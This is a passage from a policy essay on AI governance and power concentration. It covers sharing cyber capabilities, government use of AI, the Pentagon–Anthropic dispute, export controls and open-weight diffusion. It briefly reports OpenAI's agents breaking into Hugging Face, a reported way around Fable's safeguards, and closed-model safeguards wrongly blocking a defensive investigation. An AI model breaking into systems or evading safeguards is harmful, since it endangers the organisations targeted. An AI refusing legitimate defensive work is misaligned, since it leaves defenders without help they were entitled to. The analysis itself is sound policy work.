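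This is good evidence that duties can rise with size without crippling an industry, but much weaker evidence that they reduce power. The reforms aimed to make a bank's failure less harmful, and the biggest banks are still very big. Capital can absorb financial losses, but it can't undo a coup or the theft of a cyber tool. The sliding scale would be the useful part to borrow. For example, a developer could be required to give independent researchers a larger share of its compute as its share of the world's compute rose.

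### One firm, five parties or everyone

Sharing a dangerous capability reduces one actor's leverage but increases the number of people who could misuse it. Invented probabilities for a tool that finds and exploits unknown software flaws can illustrate this tradeoff.

Suppose each holder of the tool has a 2 per cent chance per year of trying to use it to seize power, and each other holder has an independent 50 per cent chance of stopping the attempt. If only one firm has the tool, nobody can stop it, and the annual risk is 2 per cent. With five holders, an attempt is more likely, but it succeeds only if all four others fail to stop it, which has a probability of 0.5⁴, or one in sixteen. The total annual risk is then about 5 × 2 per cent ÷ 16, or 0.6 per cent.

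More copies, however, make theft more likely. If criminals have a 1 per cent chance per year of stealing each copy, their chance of stealing at least one of five is about 4.9 per cent. The five parties could instead use the tool on the firm's servers, so that only one copy exists. If each of their accounts adds a 0.2 per cent chance of a leak, the total risk is about 2 per cent.

| Arrangement | Successful seizure of power | Theft or leak |
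|---|---|---|
| One firm | 2% | 1% |
| Five vetted parties, each with a copy | 0.6% | 4.9% |
| Five vetted parties on the firm's servers | 0.6%, if the firm cannot cut them off | 2% |

Handing out copies reduces the risk of a seizure of power by 1.4 percentage points but increases the risk of theft by 3.9, so it is worthwhile only if a seizure would be almost three times as bad as a theft. Access through the servers adds only 1 point to the risk of theft, so it is worthwhile even if the two would be equally bad. But server access is what Buterin describes as spreading use without spreading control. A firm that planned to abuse the tool could close the other accounts first, and its chance of success would return to 2 per cent. A contract or law that prevented the firm from closing accounts alone would therefore matter as much as the access.

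The calculation also depends on the five being independent. If they all relied on the same monitoring software, the four observers would be no better than one. The risk of a successful abuse would then be about 5 × 2 per cent × 0.5, or 5 per cent, which is higher than if a single firm held the tool. Under these assumptions, sharing lowers the risk only if at least three of the four observers work independently. Five agencies that answer to one president would probably not be independent enough, and five companies that depend on the same cloud provider might not be either. Davidson and colleagues want several parties to monitor defensive use, because a holder who claims to be repairing a flaw could be exploiting it.

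Giving everyone access to the tool prevents anyone from having an exclusive advantage, but it makes misuse practically certain. If the tool has 100 million users and one in 100,000 is a would-be attacker, there are 1,000 would-be attackers. The damage then depends on how many systems are still vulnerable. Suppose 10,000 organisations use faulty software, and each month half of those that haven't yet repaired it do so. Releasing the tool on the first day would put all 10,000 at risk, while releasing it three months later would put 1,250 at risk. General access also helps defenders that no vetted list would include, such as a small hospital that can use the tool to test its own systems.

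For cyber capabilities, these figures support giving a few independent parties access first, then the public once the important repairs are done. Project Glasswing took the first step, although Anthropic chose the participants itself. The delay needs a fixed end or an outside review, because some old equipment will never be repaired and the firm could always cite it as a reason to wait. For a capability that helps people make pathogens, a few months' head start would achieve much less, because human vulnerability to disease can't be patched the way software can. Access would have to stay within the small vetted group, and the public would depend on the group's members to monitor one another.

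## Governments as powerful actors, and regulatory capture

A government that rationed access to AI, licensed chips or voted half the shares of every large developer would gain a lot of leverage. The case for overseeing a few powerful actors therefore depends on the overseer being less dangerous than the companies it restrains. Governments can already arrest people, wage war and order a company to stop selling its product, which are powers no company has.

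### Why AI laws miss the state

The hypothetical defence ministry in the earlier comparison of triggers escaped most duties because of exemptions and definitions. Many public bodies would be even harder to cover because they buy AI instead of training it, so a compute threshold would put the duties on their suppliers. A revenue test would not work for a tax-funded agency, and a monthly-user threshold would not work for a police force that searches its own files. A use trigger could cover the police, but the EU's AI Act excludes national security, the area outsiders can see least.

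These gaps exist partly because publishing what a military system can do would help an enemy, and because California's officials have no authority to inspect the Pentagon. Legislators have also relied on other checks on government, such as courts, legislative committees and the officials who carry out its orders.

AI weakens the check that officials and soldiers place on a government. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that they can refuse unlawful orders, as several South Korean commanders did in 2024, or carry them out slowly. They can also leak. Suppose a government wants to search the messages and bank records of a million critics. At two hours per critic, the work would take about 1,100 officials a year, and any of them could talk to a journalist or stall until a court intervened. Five people with a capable AI system might finish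 in days.

The companies that supply the AI can't easily take over this role. Forethought notes that government contracts often forbid suppliers from keeping any data, and that legislatures often lack access and expertise. It also sees one advantage in automation, since AI systems leave records of their reasoning and actions that other AI systems can check. Those records protect the public only if someone outside the agency can read them.

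### Rules for the government's own AI

Forethought wants legislatures to regulate how agencies buy and use AI for military, intelligence, surveillance and law-enforcement work. It also suggests restricting where autonomous weapons can function and, like Davidson and colleagues, limiting how much force one person can command with them. In the United States, only a Defense Department directive governs these weapons, and the government could rescind it at any time. Congress passes few bills, but it has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year, and Forethought thinks such rules would be easiest to add to those.

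To enforce the rules, Forethought proposes that agencies log all their use of AI and treat the logs as federal records. Software would report suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee, and national security whistleblowers could speak to Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, would get more capacity to examine military and intelligence AI.

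Of these measures, logging does the most to make up for the potential witnesses lost to automation. If an agency replaces a thousand clerks with software, a log that it cannot alter would preserve some of what the clerks would have known. But someone still has to act on the alerts, so the protection depends on who receives them, and a committee led by the president's allies might ignore them.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) first proposed changing the AI itself. Its "law-following AI" would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. LawAI concedes in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that this is not enough, because the law has gaps and a clever system will be good at finding them. Its example is a system that combines purchased data, security-camera footage and government records to look for crimes. Every step might be legal,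 but officials could use the system against their opponents and spare their friends, and defendants can rarely prove that a prosecution was selective.

LawAI therefore wants Congress to approve the riskiest systems one at a time, much as the Senate confirms senior officials:

1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases" and bans AI in them by default. Candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments.
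2. Agencies can develop and test systems for these uses without approval. Congress would also exempt narrow AI systems in advance.
3. When a system is ready, the president sends Congress a description of it, with its safeguards, the test results, and who may use it for what.
4. Congress negotiates changes and votes on an ordinary bill to permit that deployment. The bill can include an expiry date and reporting duties.
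5. Officials who wilfully use unapproved AI in a protected area face civil and criminal penalties, and so do vendors who wilfully help them.

One objection is that Congress is gridlocked and knows little about AI. To address the lack of expertise, LawAI proposes a new research office with separate majority and minority staff, so that each party has experts it trusts. When gridlock stops Congress from acting today, the executive can still deploy whatever existing law allows. Under LawAI's default ban, a system would stay off until Congress acted. That protects liberty but could keep useful systems out of service for years, so it is important to keep the protected list short.

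The plan is weakest against a president whose party controls both chambers and whose members vote as he wishes. It could do more from January 2027, when Democrats take over Congress, although Trump could veto a bill to create it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, has used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed facts of what followed:

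- On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.
- On 26 February, Amodei refused.
- On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work that had nothing to do with defence.
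- On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.
- On 4 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

The government had much more leverage than Anthropic. Anthropic could refuse to sign and could shape the next version of Claude. But it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, change or shut down a model already on military systems, or enforce its two bans technically. Hegseth said other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. The government's measures threatened to cut Anthropic's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the value of the contract.

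The department mainly argued that the military, not a supplier, should decide among lawful uses. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception, which would be alarming in the middle of an operation. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection. After the department lost in California, the lawyer Joel Thayer defended its position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that the decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

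Anthropic replied that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. A government can already buy or collect many scattered facts about its citizens, and AI makes them easy to combine. The company also thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

"All lawful uses" has the same gap that LawAI found in law-following AI. A system that refused every illegal order would still carry out the surveillance Anthropic feared if that surveillance was legal.

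Much of this dispute took place in public, through essays, interviews and social media posts, but the government did not give its detailed reasons publicly. Anthropic saw the four-page memorandum behind the designation only after it sued. Anthropic and other outsiders still can't see how the department uses Claude.

The courts were the main check on the government, but they disagreed about how far it could go. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and had punished it without the hearing the Constitution requires. She stressed that the department remained free to choose another supplier. By the time of the ruling, the government had stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and had been discussing with the company how to use Mythos.

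The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sided with the department on 25 September. It reviewed a separate designation under a 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't use old versions forever. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deliberate subversion, not at a contractor openly enforcing its terms, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

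Both decisions can stand because they apply different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the department can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts, while Lin's injunction still blocks the broader measures. Contractors can therefore still use Claude in work for other customers.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request, as Foretek (2026) reported on 18 November in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

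So far the courts have protected a company from being cut off from the whole defence industry, which matters to any supplier considering a refusal. But neither court had to decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. That still depends on existing law and on whether any supplier agrees to help. A rule from Congress would apply to every supplier, whereas one company's refusal is a weak check if the military can buy elsewhere.

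### The June order on Fable and Mythos

The second dispute concerned the June order against Fable and Mythos. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued it in a letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States, could use either model. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

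The government had this leverage because Anthropic had not released the models' weights, so an order to one company could cut off every customer.

The government's concern was serious because a foreign intelligence service might have used the reported way around Fable's safeguards. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, relays a Reuters report that the government's letter mentioned military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details. It wanted a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence.

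The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies three departures from earlier practice:

- The department treated the model itself as a controlled technology. Earlier rules had covered a model's weights.
- It treated remote use of a model as an export. Its own published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had held that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to change that.
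- It cited rules about military intelligence in particular countries, but applied the licence requirement to every foreign person in the world.

Mayer Brown nevertheless thinks the reported hacking capabilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

Anthropic published its statement the same day, so the public quickly learned of the order but not the evidence behind it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down, and the case was still pending when the order ended. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he also wrote in his second letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models, but did not explain what that meant.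 Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June.

Congress examined the order only afterwards. At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, said no other agency had formally reviewed it and that the law did not require it. He said the decision rested on the government's own assessment, and would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had prompted it. S&P Global (2026) also quotes his remark that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the president's June executive order. In that executive order, the president asks developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, and describes this as voluntary. After Kessler's remark, a developer would have good reason to treat the request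 as compulsory.

Negotiation ended the order before any judge ruled on it. An 18-day restriction may be reasonable if it fixes a dangerous flaw, but officials could use the same procedure against a company they disliked. A deadline on the emergency power would reduce that risk. Under the 72-hour limit in Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal, the June order would have lapsed on the evening of 15 June unless a court had extended it.

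In both disputes, officials used general powers over purchasing and exports instead of a law written for AI. Governments can heavily pressure AI companies even where no AI regulator exists, so declining to create one would not have prevented either dispute. A new law could still make the problem worse, depending on what it authorised. Chip licences and compulsory approval give officials a new way to coerce companies, so they need much stronger safeguards than disclosure laws, which give officials information but no power to switch anything off.

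### Do rules protect the largest firms?

Another danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. In AI, critics fear that rules for the largest firms will entrench them and let them define which dangers count. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made this argument in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Responding to proposals to license powerful models, he predicted that strict licensing and surveillance would probably fail or backfire by concentrating power. He thought regulators should focus on how people use AI, not on who may develop it. The Trump administration made a version of the argument in 2026, when it accused companies that wanted to coordinate their pace of "moat-digging".

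Supporters of oversight reply that high thresholds exempt small firms. No student, hospital or ordinary start-up comes close to California's threshold of $500 million in revenue or to Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold of $1 billion in research spending.

This answers much, but not all, of the complaint about costs. Suppose compliance costs any large developer $5 million a year. That is 1 per cent of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million, and 0.025 per cent for one with $20 billion. Relative to revenue, the burden is 40 times heavier on the smaller company, which is the one most likely to challenge the leaders. A duty that grew with revenue or compute would reduce the difference.

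Thresholds also don't address Howard's worry about access. A start-up that is exempt under the thresholds may still depend on models that larger companies own. If a rule stopped those companies from publishing weights, the start-up would lose a source of technology.

Capture can also produce weak rules. An incumbent that wants protection from competitors has reason to favour duties too expensive for them to meet, while one that wants to be left alone has reason to favour vague duties, narrow definitions and no inspectors. The record in California fits the second pattern better. The legislature dropped compulsory outside assessments from SB 53 and narrowed its whistleblower protection, and companies write the frameworks that bind them. This does not prove that companies caused the changes, because legislators may have wanted a bill that the governor would sign.

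Several kinds of evidence could help to separate entrenchment from useful oversight:

| What to look for | Suggests entrenchment | Suggests useful oversight | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth near the threshold | Developers stay just below it or sell themselves to a leader | Developers pass it at the usual rate | Too early, since two of the three state laws start in January 2027 |
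| Lobbying | Leaders support costly duties and oppose relief for challengers | Leaders resist duties that mainly bind them | Mixed: OpenAI opposed SB 1047, then asked for a stronger SB 53 |
| Definition of danger | Officials keep the companies' definition after it misses a serious incident | Officials add dangers that companies left out | California had not yet changed its definition after the Hugging Face attack |
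| Enforcement | Penalties fall mainly on smaller firms | Officials also act against the leaders | California has sued OpenAI, under older laws |

Lobbying is the hardest of these to interpret. A company may support a rule because it believes in it, because the rule will hurt a rival, or because it expects something worse without it. How a company responds to a proposal that would cost it more than its competitors is more informative.

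A fall in the number of frontier developers would not prove entrenchment either, because rising training costs could have the same effect. The difference between the European and American thresholds offers a better test. About fifteen models have training compute between the two, so their developers have heavier duties in Europe than under the American state laws. If those developers delay or cancel European launches much more often than the leaders do, the rules are probably holding back challengers. If they don't, the entrenchment argument is weaker, at least for disclosure duties.

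The dispute over Anthropic also shows a government putting pressure on a company, the reverse of regulatory capture. The government was trying to make a supplier do what it wanted, and competitors that accepted its terms stood to gain the business. A regulator that could reward obedient developers with contracts or early approval would be dangerous even if no company had captured it.

### Overseers who watch one another

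Brin's two-way transparency suggests that companies and officials should each have to answer to the other. In practice this means dividing the work so that nobody can both give an order and hide it. Forethought's logs, LawAI's research office and a deadline on emergency powers would all help, and so would these rules:

- **Orders to companies.** A developer could tell the public about any government order to restrict, alter or hand over a model. Officials who wanted secrecy would have to persuade a judge, and the secrecy would expire.
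- **Government use.** A body that answers to the legislature would control a copy of each agency's logs.
- **Auditors.** Evaluators inside companies would report to more than one authority, and neither the company nor a single minister could dismiss them.

Forethought also wants a plan ready in case a government takes over frontier development in a crisis. The plan would include a board with members from several institutions, compulsory outside audits and an end date. Such a plan is easier to agree on before anyone knows who will be in charge of the project.

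People outside these institutions can help too. Forethought suggests that AI researchers agree on uses they will refuse to support, since their employers would struggle to replace them. The Pentagon case offered a small sign of this when employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, and retired senior officers filed briefs supporting Anthropic (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Researchers will lose some of this leverage if AI takes over their work.

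Mutual oversight is also limited because verification lets more parties see a violation but does not give them the power to stop it, as arms control has shown. In the early 1990s, international inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples and reported this to the United Nations Security Council. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles but could not make Russia comply, and the treaty ended in 2019.

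An AI agreement between the United States and China would have the same weakness. Joint inspections could show each side what the other was doing in declared data centres, but if one broke the rules, the other could only protest, retaliate or leave. Countries with no control over the supply of chips could do even less. The main benefit would be earlier warning, which matters if it gives the other side time to respond.

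Domestic oversight has an advantage here because courts can give orders that officials normally obey. The government complied with Judge Lin's preliminary injunction for more than five months while still arguing that she was wrong. But judges have no troops, so this check also depends on officials who will obey a court over their own superiors. If AI systems replace those officials, someone will have to design the systems to stop when a court orders it, even if the president tells them to continue.

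## How long dangerous capabilities stay with a few actors

Courts, auditors and legislators can supervise a handful of AI developers, but they cannot supervise everyone with a computer in the same way. The first premise in the case for monitoring a few actors was that the most dangerous capabilities stay with them long enough to matter. The third was that overseeing those actors restricts liberty less than monitoring everyone. The third premise depends on the first, because if a dangerous capability spreads, more and more people have to be monitored, until the monitoring covers much of the population.

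Capabilities spread when someone publishes or steals a model's weights, or when other developers train equivalent models as training gets cheaper. Publication is currently the faster route.

### How far open-weight models trail

In May 2026, Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the frontier had not been significantly ahead of that model. The average lag was four months, compared with three in an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025.

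Epoch AI's test for whether an open model has caught up is generous to open models. Index scores are estimates, so the researchers recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. Requiring a strictly higher score lengthens the lag to six months. Epoch AI adds that the real gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading companies do not always release their best models. If a developer uses a model in-house for three months before releasing it, outsiders are three months further behind than the measured lag.

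The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills directly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the strongest open-weight model at the time. AISI used two kinds of test:

- **Narrow tasks.** On 70 tasks that each test a specific skill, such as reverse engineering, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier.
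- **Simulated networks.** Here a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months before.

AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from a small set of networks that lack the active defenders a well-protected company would have. AISI's internal tests in 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills comparable to those of a model from February, but its overall ability comparable to that of one from December 2025.

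By October, Z.ai had a stronger model, GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scored 160 on a cyber version of Epoch's index, just below GPT-5.5 at 162 and Claude Mythos Preview at 165, both from April. That is a lag of six to seven months. Epoch and AISI use different methods, so the figures do not show that the gap widened after July.

The lag also varies by task. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed both at turning vulnerabilities into working attacks. In a later test by the evaluation company Vals, a DeepSeek model that anyone can download met 73 per cent of the goals in two simulated break-ins, against 81 per cent for a restricted OpenAI model. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane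 de top*, which relays the results from WIRED, adds that an attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

Dangerous hacking capabilities stay with a few actors for perhaps four to seven months after a model's release. That is enough time to warn the owners of vulnerable systems and repair many of those systems, but much less than most legislatures need to pass a law.

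### How fast the compute requirement falls

If nobody publishes the weights, a newcomer has to train a model, and the compute this takes falls every year. An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 1.25 × 10²² FLOP a year, so a training run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 8,000 H100-years. If the compute needed for the same capability falls threefold a year, after four years it takes:

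8,000 ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 99 H100-years

If it falls sixfold a year, it takes:

8,000 ÷ 6⁴ ≈ 6 H100-years

The table shows how many chips someone would need to finish that run in three months, at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each.

| Yearly fall in compute | H100-years after four years | Chips for a three-month run | Who would need monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 32,000 ($1 billion) | A few companies and states |
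| Threefold | 99 | 400 ($12 million) | Mid-sized companies, universities, many cloud customers |
| Sixfold | 6 | 25 ($770,000) | Small firms, single research groups, wealthy individuals |
| Tenfold | 0.8 | 3 ($100,000) | Almost anyone who can buy or rent a few chips |

At the threefold rate, a regulator could still rely mostly on cloud providers and chip sellers, though it would have to deal with thousands of organisations instead of a few. At the sixfold rate, a cluster of 16 H100s could finish the run in under five months. That is the largest cluster that could stay unregistered under the international agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, so a rule meant for a few companies would have to cover small offices too. But the calculation ignores memory. A few chips might be fast enough for the run but have too little memory to hold the model, which could keep the number of capable owners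 lower for a while.

Nobody knows how fast the training compute needed for a given capability is falling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold fall each year. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds an annual fall of 16- to 60-fold among models from 2023 to 2025. If the rate stayed at sixtyfold for four years, a single H100 could then match the capability of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about five hours. That implausible result is a good reason not to project such a rate far ahead.

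The estimates differ so much partly because the data are sparse. A common method is to choose a level of capability, find models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this for every capability level with at least three such models. Developers rarely disclose their training compute. Some also tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

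A more serious problem is that the gains may depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the older LSTM. According to the Epoch essay, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to much larger runs, the study attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as compute grows. If that is right, small developers gain less from new methods than large ones, and the requirement would fall more slowly than in the table as it approaches a few chips. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusion about larger models relies on extrapolating by a factor of 100,000.

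Better data may explain much of the rest. The Epoch essay cites DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger "teacher" model, which kept 97 per cent of the teacher's capabilities using 3 per cent of its training compute. Training a model this way requires access to the teacher, so a company that keeps its best model in-house slows diffusion, but it also keeps the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues.

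### Do small developers catch up anyway?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that money will eventually buy very little advantage. Their model starts from an empirical scaling law for loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is training compute in FLOP, and loss cannot fall below 1.7, however much compute is used. Each extra unit of compute therefore reduces loss by less than the one before.

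In one model, two developers both start with $1,000, enough for 10²⁰ FLOP. The small developer's budget stays the same, while the leader's grows 3.57-fold a year. Each year, cheaper chips give both of them 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better methods make that compute 2.8 times as effective. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year and the leader's 14-fold.

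The gap in loss between the leader and the small developer first grows and then shrinks. With these numbers, it peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, falls to 0.09 after ten and is about 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year, the leader spends roughly 340,000 times as much as the small developer, but both are so close to the minimum loss that the extra spending makes little difference to it.

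The most doubtful assumption behind this result is that everyone gets better methods at the same time, since companies keep many of their methods secret. If the small developer instead benefits from cheaper chips but gets no new methods at all, the gap peaks at about 0.55 after almost six years. After twenty years it is still 0.30, which is larger than the peak in the original example. Reality is somewhere between these extremes, because researchers publish, change jobs and copy one another. Under this model, small developers probably catch up in the long run, but when they do depends heavily on how well the leaders keep secrets.

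Another assumption is that a small difference in loss means a small difference in what a model can do. Gundlach and colleagues recognise that this assumption may fail when a task has many steps. If one model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and another 98 per cent, their chances of completing 50 steps in a row are about 61 and 36 per cent. Small differences can also decide a contest between opponents.

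The scaling law also describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning and model-generated data, and Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their conclusion applies to models trained this way. Their data are mixed. Models that cost 50 cents to $1 per million tokens to run had come much closer to the best models on a standard test. But models of a fixed size, a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, seemed to be keeping the same distance or falling further behind. This fits the evidence on open weights, since the cost of using a strong model falls much faster than the cost of training one independently.

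Some researchers call the period in which large developers are far ahead a "governance window". During this period, regulation can be more targeted, and trusted organisations can learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them. The researchers also warn that small groups could use it to accumulate power.

Diffusion also leaves the largest owners of compute with two advantages. They get each new capability first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate the leading run in four years would take 5 million H100-years. They can also run far more copies of the models everyone else has, which *Meek Models* leaves out because it compares one model with another. Diffusion is therefore a strong objection to relying on oversight of a few companies to prevent misuse by everyone else, but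 a weak objection to overseeing what those companies might do themselves.

### Harms that need only one capable model

A head start helps more against some harms than others. Certain harms depend on absolute capability, meaning whether a model is good enough to do the job. If a model can guide a small group through making a dangerous pathogen, it makes little difference to the group that a company has a better one. Relative capability matters more in a contest between attackers and defenders, because a defender with better AI may find a flaw before the attacker does.

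Hacking is mostly a contest between attackers and defenders, and there is some evidence that early access helps defenders. Mediafax reproduces a post summarising a paper on 13 companies that received Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The companies disclosed about 120 per cent more software flaws than expected from a comparison with 267 Chinese technology firms. The gain falls to about 40 per cent in a comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms. Because Anthropic picked the participants, they may also have differed from other companies in ways the paper cannot correct for.

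Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were already public but had not yet reached users. A fix shows an attacker where the flaw was. GLM-5.3 turned these fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders had better AI at the time, but it could not help users who were still waiting for the update.

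Observers disagree about how much harm has followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if the Mythos weights had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level and little had changed. After a wave of critical vulnerabilities in October, he largely stands by this but is nervous. He points out that a working attack is one step of several, since someone using the Firefox flaw would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. But Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Two months without a catastrophe is some evidence against the most alarming predictions about cyber risk, but almost no evidence about pathogens.

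Open models can also help the defence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, safeguards on closed models misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic who thinks such benefits are overstated because attackers such as ransomware crews can change tactics in a week, faster than defenders such as hospitals can.

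### What governments can do after a capability spreads

One response is to widen the monitoring of compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how governments could do this. Barnett, who works at MIRI, wants governments to keep the option of stopping AI development. As training gets more efficient, they would have to lower the compute threshold and register smaller clusters. If developers learned to train across many small sites, governments could cap the memory of unregistered clusters, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or assign intelligence agencies to the search. Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

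Protecting privacy becomes much harder once a dangerous model exists. Officials can check training by counting chips and operations, without reading anyone's work. But a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train may run on a few, so containing it means monitoring inference. Barnett mentions two ways to do this. Inspectors could look for forbidden tasks, such as weapons development, which would require some knowledge of what people ask the models. Or they could verify that chips run only approved models, which reveals less about users but lets governments decide what software people may use.

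Either method would have to reach many homes, because Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier's performance within a year. Monitoring that many homes would be population surveillance, even though it would cover only what people do with their computers. The third premise would then be false for that capability.

A government could instead restrict possession of dangerous models. But the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Enforcing a ban on possession would mean searching private devices, and the ban would mostly affect people who obey the law. A ban on publishing dangerous weights is easier to enforce because it applies to only a few developers. Z.ai at first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, so even a developer committed to open weights can release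 a model in stages. But a publishing ban works only before release and only where the government can reach the developer. It would also face industry opposition, since more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in July not to prohibit open weights.

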